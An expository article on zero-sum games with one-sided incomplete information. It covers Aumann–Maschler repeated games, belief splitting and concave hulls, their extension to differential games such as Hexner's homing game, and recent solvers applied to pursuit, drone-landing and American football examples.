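In a model introduced by Aumann and Maschler, chance picks one of several payoff matrices, and only player 1 learns which. The players use that matrix at every stage. They see each other's actions, but player 2 does not see the payoffs. The game is zero-sum, and player 1 wants to maximize the long-run average payoff. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) explains the theory with small examples.

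Suppose there are two possible matrices, a and b, and a has probability p. Player 1 gets 1 in matrix a if both players choose their first action, and in matrix b if both choose their second. All other payoffs are 0. If player 1 always chose the action that can give 1, player 2 would learn the matrix after one stage and choose the other action from then on, so player 1 would get nothing in the long run.

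If player 1 instead ignores the private information, the players are in effect playing the average matrix, where player 1's payoff is p if both choose their first action and 1 − p if both choose their second. Player 1's best strategy is then to choose the first action with probability 1 − p. Whatever player 2 does, the expected payoff is p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when the matrices are equally likely.

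Let u(p) be the value of the game when player 1 reveals nothing. Player 1 can also reveal something, by choosing between two signals with probabilities that depend on the matrix. Player 2's belief then moves to p₁ with probability λ and to p₂ with probability 1 − λ. The average belief cannot change:

p = λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂

Player 1 can produce any *splitting* of the belief that satisfies this equation by sending the signal for p₁ with probability λp₁/p when the matrix is a, and with probability λ(1 − p₁)/(1 − p) when it is b. If player 1 then reveals nothing more, the average payoff is λu(p₁) + (1 − λ)u(p₂), which lies on the line segment between two points on the graph of u. The best splitting therefore gives the *concave hull* of u, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Aumann and Maschler proved that this is the value of the long game.

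In the example, p(1 − p) is concave, so splitting cannot help and player 1 should reveal nothing. If we change each payoff of 1 to −1, the value without revealing becomes −p(1 − p). This function is convex and equals 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, so its concave hull is 0 everywhere. Player 1 should then reveal the matrix completely, and can always choose the safe action afterward.

Renault also gives a game in which the best strategy reveals only part of the information. The matrices are equally likely, and player 1 chooses the row:

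| | a, left | a, middle | a, right | b, left | b, middle | b, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If player 1 reveals nothing, player 2 chooses right and the average payoff is 0. If player 1 reveals everything, player 2 chooses middle in a and left in b, and the payoff is again 0. But player 1 can pick one row at the start and repeat it forever, picking top with probability 3/4 in a and 1/4 in b. After seeing top, player 2 believes that the matrix is a with probability 3/4, and top gives player 1 an average of 3, 1 or 1, depending on the column. Bottom is symmetric, with a and b swapped, so player 1 earns at least 1 on average.

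Player 1 cannot do better than the concave hull in the long run, because a belief that stays the same on average can move only a limited amount in total. With two equally likely matrices, Renault's bound implies that the belief changes by at most 0.05 per stage on average over 100 stages, and by at most 0.005 over 10,000. Player 1 therefore reveals almost nothing at most stages, and at those stages can earn little more than u at the current belief. This argument depends on the payoff being a long-run average. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) show that for a broader class of long-run payoffs, player 1 can still guarantee the concave hull, but player 2 may be unable to prevent player 1 from getting more, so the game may have no value.

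### Why a few actions are enough

Cardaliaguet extended this theory to differential games in 2007. The informed player in these papers usually minimizes a cost, so the concave hull becomes a *convex hull*, the largest convex function that is nowhere above the original. In a repeated game, player 1 needs to split the belief only once, at the start. In a chase, the positions and the remaining time keep changing, so the best moment to reveal something may come later, and there may be several such moments. The calculation therefore takes a hull at every time step, working backward from the end:

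V(t, x, p) = vex { min over u of max over v of [V(t + τ, x′, p) + τ · l(x, u, v, p)] }

Here x is the players' positions and velocities, u and v are the informed and uninformed players' controls, and x′ is the state after a time step of length τ. The running cost l is an average over the types, weighted by the belief p. The part in curly brackets is the value if the informed player reveals nothing during this step, and "vex" takes its convex hull over all beliefs.

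The formula lets the uninformed player respond to u, although the players really move at the same time. This makes no difference under *Isaacs' condition*, which concerns the combined effect of the controls on the motion and the running cost. At any instant, the minimum over u of the maximum over v of this effect must equal the maximum over v of the minimum over u. Neither player then gains by seeing the other's control first, so neither needs to randomize to be unpredictable. The condition holds if each player's control contributes separately to the motion and the cost. It fails if, for example, the controls lie between −1 and 1, do not affect the motion, and give the informed player a running cost of (u − v)². If the informed player chose first, it would choose 0 and its cost could be as high as 1, whereas if it chose second, it could copy v and reduce the cost to 0.

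With private types, Isaacs' condition has to hold for the average over types. For example, in the first repeated game above, player 2 has a safe action in each matrix, so neither player needs to randomize if both know the matrix, but both must randomize in the average matrix. *A Differential Game with Symmetric Incomplete Information on Probabilistic Initial Condition* (2025) therefore assumes a version of the condition that averages over what the players do not know. *Differential games with asymmetric information and without Isaacs' condition* (Buckdahn, Quincampoix and colleagues, 2014) proves that the game still has a value without the condition if players can randomize suitably. But players may then randomize just to be unpredictable, and the argument that limits the number of actions no longer works.

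*Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2025) uses this structure to handle continuous actions. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; "2p0s" means two-player zero-sum) proves the key theorem that, with I types, the informed player needs at most I actions at each decision and the uninformed player needs at most I + 1.

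Each action moves the informed player and changes the belief. Once we fix the belief that an action should lead to, Isaacs' condition guarantees a single best action for that belief, so the proof can treat the informed player as choosing how to split the belief. With two types, a point on the convex hull lies on a line segment between at most two points of the original function, and with three types, it lies in a triangle formed by at most three. In general, with I types, I beliefs are enough, with one action for each. All the types use the same actions, but with different probabilities.

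In a game with K stages and U actions per player, an ordinary tree has about U²ᴷ paths. The theorem reduces this to Iᴷ for the informed player and (I + 1)ᴷ for the uninformed player. With two types (I = 2) and ten stages, the counts are 1,024 and 59,049, regardless of the number of actions. CFR keeps a regret for every action, so the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of actions.

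### A separate calculation for each player

The informed player's calculation needs only the uninformed player's best replies, and not the strategy that this player will use in equilibrium. A zero-sum version of the beer-and-quiche game, which Ghimire and colleagues work through, shows why the two can differ. The table gives the customer's payoffs, and the bully gets the opposite:

| | Beer, bully fights | Beer, bully runs | Quiche, bully fights | Quiche, bully runs |
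|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surly | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wimpy | −2 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The customer maximizes here, so we need a concave hull again. Suppose the customer is surly with probability 1/3. If both types order quiche, the bully fights and the customer expects −1/3. If both order beer, the customer expects −2/3. The concave hull is higher, at −1/6, on the line between the value −1 at belief 0 and the value 2/3 at belief 2/3. Splitting the belief between these two points gives the customer's strategy without computing the bully's. Surly customers always order beer, and wimps order it with probability 1/4.

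After a beer order, the bully loses 2/3 on average whether he fights or runs, so either is a best reply. But if he always ran, a wimp would get 0 from beer and only −1 from quiche, and would always order beer. The bully's strategy therefore has to make beer no better than quiche for a wimp. We extend the straight part of the hull to both ends, which gives −1 for a customer who is certainly wimpy and 1.5 for one who is certainly surly. The bully should let each type get at most these amounts. If he fights with probability f after beer, a surly customer gets 1 + f and a wimp gets −2f, so both limits hold only if f is 1/2. After quiche, the bully always fights.

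In general, the uninformed player keeps a list with one limit for each type, similar to an α-vector in HSVI. This list replaces the belief in the *dual game*, where the uninformed player chooses a strategy whose worst result across types, measured relative to each type's limit, is as good as possible. After each stage, the player adjusts each limit for the cost that type would have incurred from the observed actions. A belief over I types has only I − 1 free numbers because probabilities add up to 1, but the list has I, so the uninformed player may need one more action than the informed player.

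### Hexner's homing game

Hexner solved a pursuit game of this kind exactly in 1979, and the game has become the standard test for these methods. One player knows which of two points is the target. Each player's cost is quadratic in its controls and in its final distance from the target. The informed player minimizes its own cost minus the opponent's, so it tries to finish closer to the target than the opponent does, while using little effort and making the opponent use a lot.

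The solution has a *critical time*. Until then, the informed player moves as if it did not know the target and heads for the prior-weighted average of the two points. It then turns towards the true target, and the opponent immediately does the same.

Suppose the targets are equally likely and both players start at rest halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each. Each player chooses its acceleration, which costs R times its square per unit of time, and the final squared distance has a weight of 1. Until the target is revealed, both stay where they are. If a player then has h units of time left, its lowest possible cost is

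c(h) = 1 / (1 + h³/(3R))

In the published settings, the game lasts for 1 unit of time, and R is 0.025 for the informed player and 0.1 for the opponent in the direction that separates the targets. These are the costs for different choices of when to reveal the target:

| Time of revelation | Informed player's cost | Opponent's cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | 0.231 | −0.161 |
| 0.47 | 0.333 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
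| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Waiting hurts both players, but a short delay hurts the less agile opponent more. The difference is lowest when h³ = 3√(R₁R₂) = 0.15, so the informed player should reveal the target at time 0.47. With ten time steps, the best time is 0.5. If we swapped R₁ and R₂, the informed player would do best never to reveal the target.

This solution follows the same rule as the two repeated games. If the belief is p, staying hidden for longer changes the informed player's cost by 4p(1 − p)D compared with revealing the target at once, where D is a number that depends on the delay. Before the critical time, D is negative for waiting until that time, so the change in cost is a convex function of p. The function is then its own convex hull, and the informed player reveals nothing. After the critical time, D is positive for any further delay, so the function is concave. Its convex hull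 is 0, and the informed player reveals everything.

Extra constraints can make the solution more complicated. In *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the informed player loses if the opponent comes within 0.05 of it, as a football attacker might lose by being tackled. Hexner's strategy can then take the informed player too close to the opponent. The informed player instead tries to keep its distance, and sometimes randomizes so that its movement only partly reveals the target. It conceals its target most when it is about equally far from both possible targets.

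### Searching over when to reveal

The fastest solver for such games comes from Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*. It requires linear motion and quadratic costs, and separates the decision about what to reveal from the decision about how to move. The solver builds a tree in which every node has I branches, one for each action that the informed player might need. It then repeats these steps:

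1. Choose, for every node and type, the probability of taking each branch.
2. Work forward through the tree, using Bayes' rule to calculate the belief at every node.
3. Work backward with Riccati equations to find both players' best controls on each branch and the expected cost at each node.
4. Calculate how a small change in each branch probability would affect the cost at the start, and adjust the probabilities to lower it.

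In the third step, the cost at every node is a quadratic function of the state, as it was in the chases where beliefs did not depend on the players' actions. The cost stays quadratic because the belief here depends only on the branch, so fixing the branch probabilities makes every belief in the tree a known number. The solver uses these numbers to average the types' costs, solves linear equations for the controls, and averages the resulting quadratic functions over the branches. It never has to freeze beliefs, so it preserves the informed player's incentives to hide or reveal information.

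Every operation in the tree is differentiable, so standard software can calculate the effects in the fourth step by working backward through the operations. However, the search over branch probabilities is not convex and can stop at a solution that is not the best. If all the probabilities start equal, the search does not move. Suppose the belief is 1/2 and the value without revealing is 4p(1 − p)D. Splitting the belief into 1/2 + δ and 1/2 − δ changes the value to (1 − 4δ²)D. The improvement is proportional to δ², so the slope at δ = 0 is zero even when revealing everything would be best. The search therefore has to start from unequal probabilities.

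On Hexner's game, the computed paths match the exact ones in a plot, but Ghimire and colleagues do not report a numerical error. The informed player reveals the target at about t = 0.5, as it should. Solving the game from scratch took less than a minute, compared with five minutes for their previous method.

They also tested a drone that tries to land in one of two zones while an opponent interferes. The game has ten stages and an eight-dimensional state, made up of each player's position and velocity in a plane. Random disturbances changed the opponent's velocity, and the drone solved the rest of the game again at each stage. Each solution took 71.5 milliseconds on average over 1,600 runs, with a standard deviation of 59.6, which the paper describes as about ten solutions a second. Later solutions are easier to compute because fewer stages remain, and with five left the tree has 32 paths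 instead of 1,024.

Solving again lowered the drone's cost by 0.105 on average, but the standard deviation was 0.366, so it did not help every time. The disturbances affected only the opponent, so they did not hide the drone's signals. If noise obscured the informed player's own actions, that player could no longer move the belief to an exact value, and the theorem about the number of actions would not apply.

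The tree still grows as Iᴷ. With two types, ten stages require about 4,000 branch probabilities, and twenty require about 4.2 million. With three types, ten stages require about 266,000. In Hexner's game most of this tree is unnecessary, because the informed player splits the belief only once. But the time of the split is unknown until the game is solved.

### Twenty-two football players

For games that are not linear-quadratic, Ghimire and colleagues optimize all the paths in the tree directly, using neural networks to represent the strategies. Their largest example is an American football play with 11 players on each side, where each team acts as a single decision-maker. Every player can accelerate in any direction in a plane. When opponents come close, the model gradually blends their velocities to imitate a tackle.

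The offence has chosen one of two plays, and the defence knows only the probability of each. In one, the running back tries to push straight up the field. In the other, the quarterback throws, which the model represents by rewarding the offence for how far its furthest attacker gets. If each coordinate of every player's acceleration could take only ten values, a game tree with ten stages would have about 10⁴⁴⁰ paths. The offence needs only 1,024 paths, and the program found a solution in 30 minutes on a laptop.

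In this solution, the offence hides its choice for half a second. The paper compares this with a coaching analysis that suggests about one second in real games, but the simulated players and payoffs are too simple for this to be strong evidence. A better check is the estimated gain to either team from deviating, which fell during training. The teams' movements also changed little when either switched to its best reply.

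No other algorithm played the football game. The comparisons with other methods all use Hexner's game, where the exact solution is known. In a version with one stage and between 16 and 144 actions per player, the running times of CFR+ (a faster variant of CFR) and two other methods for discrete actions rose with the number of actions. The new method, called CAMS, works with continuous actions directly. In a version with four stages, the running times on the same type of processor were these:

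| Method | Actions per player | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CAMS | Continuous | 17 hours |
| JPSPG, which estimates gradients from random changes | Continuous | 24 hours |
| DeepCFR, which combines CFR with neural networks | 9 | 29 hours |
| DeepCFR | 16 | 34 hours |

CAMS's actions were also much closer to the exact ones. This measure favours CAMS over DeepCFR, which chooses from only 9 or 16 actions and may have none close to the exact one. JPSPG does not have this restriction but still did worse than CAMS.

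In another test, Ghimire and colleagues gave reinforcement learning methods 100 actions per player. PPO and a related method, MMD, failed to find the equilibrium in the one-stage game, probably because the equilibrium gives almost every action zero probability, while the usual convergence guarantees for such methods require every action to have positive probability. A third method, R-NaD, did better. A version of the learning method that used only the few necessary actions came close to the exact solution.

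CAMS is also inexact. With ten stages, it revealed the target at time 0.60 on average instead of 0.5. It works backward, computing values for all positions and beliefs. The bound on its computing time grows exponentially with the number of stages because errors accumulate. First correcting the values on a coarser time grid cut the computing time for ten stages from 27.6 hours to 10.9.

### Unexpected moves and PBE

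All these methods are designed to find a Nash equilibrium. Ghimire and colleagues prove that strategies from the discrete-time game come as close as desired to an equilibrium of the continuous-time game if the time steps are short enough. The informed player's calculation covers every state and belief, so an exact solution would remain optimal after any mistake by the opponent. The opponent's moves do not change the belief, because the opponent knows nothing about the type.

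Unexpected moves by the informed player are harder to handle. If the equilibrium uses two accelerations out of a continuum, every other acceleration is off path, including one that differs only by a rounding error. The belief after such a move doesn't affect the value of the game, and Renault lets it be arbitrary. But a PBE requires a belief under which the uninformed player's response is optimal.

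We can use the dual game to find a response first, and then look for a belief that justifies it. Suppose the customer in the zero-sum beer-and-quiche game is surly with probability 0.8. Both types order beer, the bully runs, and the surly customer gets 1 while the wimp gets 0. If a customer unexpectedly orders quiche and the bully fights with probability f, a surly customer gets f and a wimp gets 2 − 3f. The margins below the limits of 1 and 0 are 1 − f for the surly type and 3f − 2 for the wimp. The smaller margin is largest when f is 3/4. This response is optimal if the bully believes that a customer who orders quiche is surly with probability 3/4, because fighting and running then both give the customer 1/2 on average. Adding this belief gives a PBE. There are others, such as one in which the bully always fights after quiche and believes that the customer is probably a wimp.

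This works more generally. De Meyer proved for repeated games, and Cardaliaguet for differential games, that an optimal strategy in the dual game is also optimal in the original game for a suitable belief. After an unexpected move, the uninformed player can therefore continue with the dual strategy, and we can assign a belief that makes it optimal. In a PBE of the discrete-time game, the informed player must also continue with an equilibrium strategy for that belief, and any type with zero probability under the belief must play its own best reply. If the uninformed player makes a mistake, both players can start again from the current state and belief.

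The 2026 solver computes only the informed player's strategy and the opponent's best reply on each branch. That reply may not be an equilibrium strategy, as the bully's choice after beer shows. Ghimire and colleagues leave a fast solver for the uninformed player to future work, because a solver cannot use the linear-quadratic structure as fully in the dual game.

### Private types on both sides, and general-sum payoffs

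A zero-sum game can still have a value if both players have private types. *Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information* (2014) describes Cardaliaguet's result for independently drawn types. Under Isaacs' condition, the value exists and is convex in the belief about the minimizer's type and concave in the belief about the maximizer's type.

With one-sided information, the informed player can work out the opponent's best reply to each action, because the opponent has no private type. If the opponent also has a type, its reply depends on that type and reveals something about it. The players' calculations are then no longer separate, because each player has to consider both beliefs and how both players will change them. The tree with I branches per node no longer describes the game.

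With general-sum payoffs, the hull itself can give the wrong answer. In the zero-sum beer-and-quiche game, the bully fights half the time after beer, which keeps wimps willing to randomize and also minimizes the customer's payoff. In a general-sum game, the uninformed player may have no reason to choose the response that keeps the other player willing to randomize. The hull then gives the payoff the informed player could get by announcing a strategy and being held to it. That was the problem in the Exposing game, where one type would rather imitate the other than follow the announced strategy.

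General-sum games also have no single value to compute. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* instead characterizes the set of equilibrium payoffs, and simplifies this by considering equilibria in which the informed player reveals information in only finitely many periods. One revelation at the start is enough in a zero-sum repeated game, but *Repeated games with incomplete information* (2014) points to general-sum games without discounting in which no finite number of revelations can even approximate some equilibrium payoffs.
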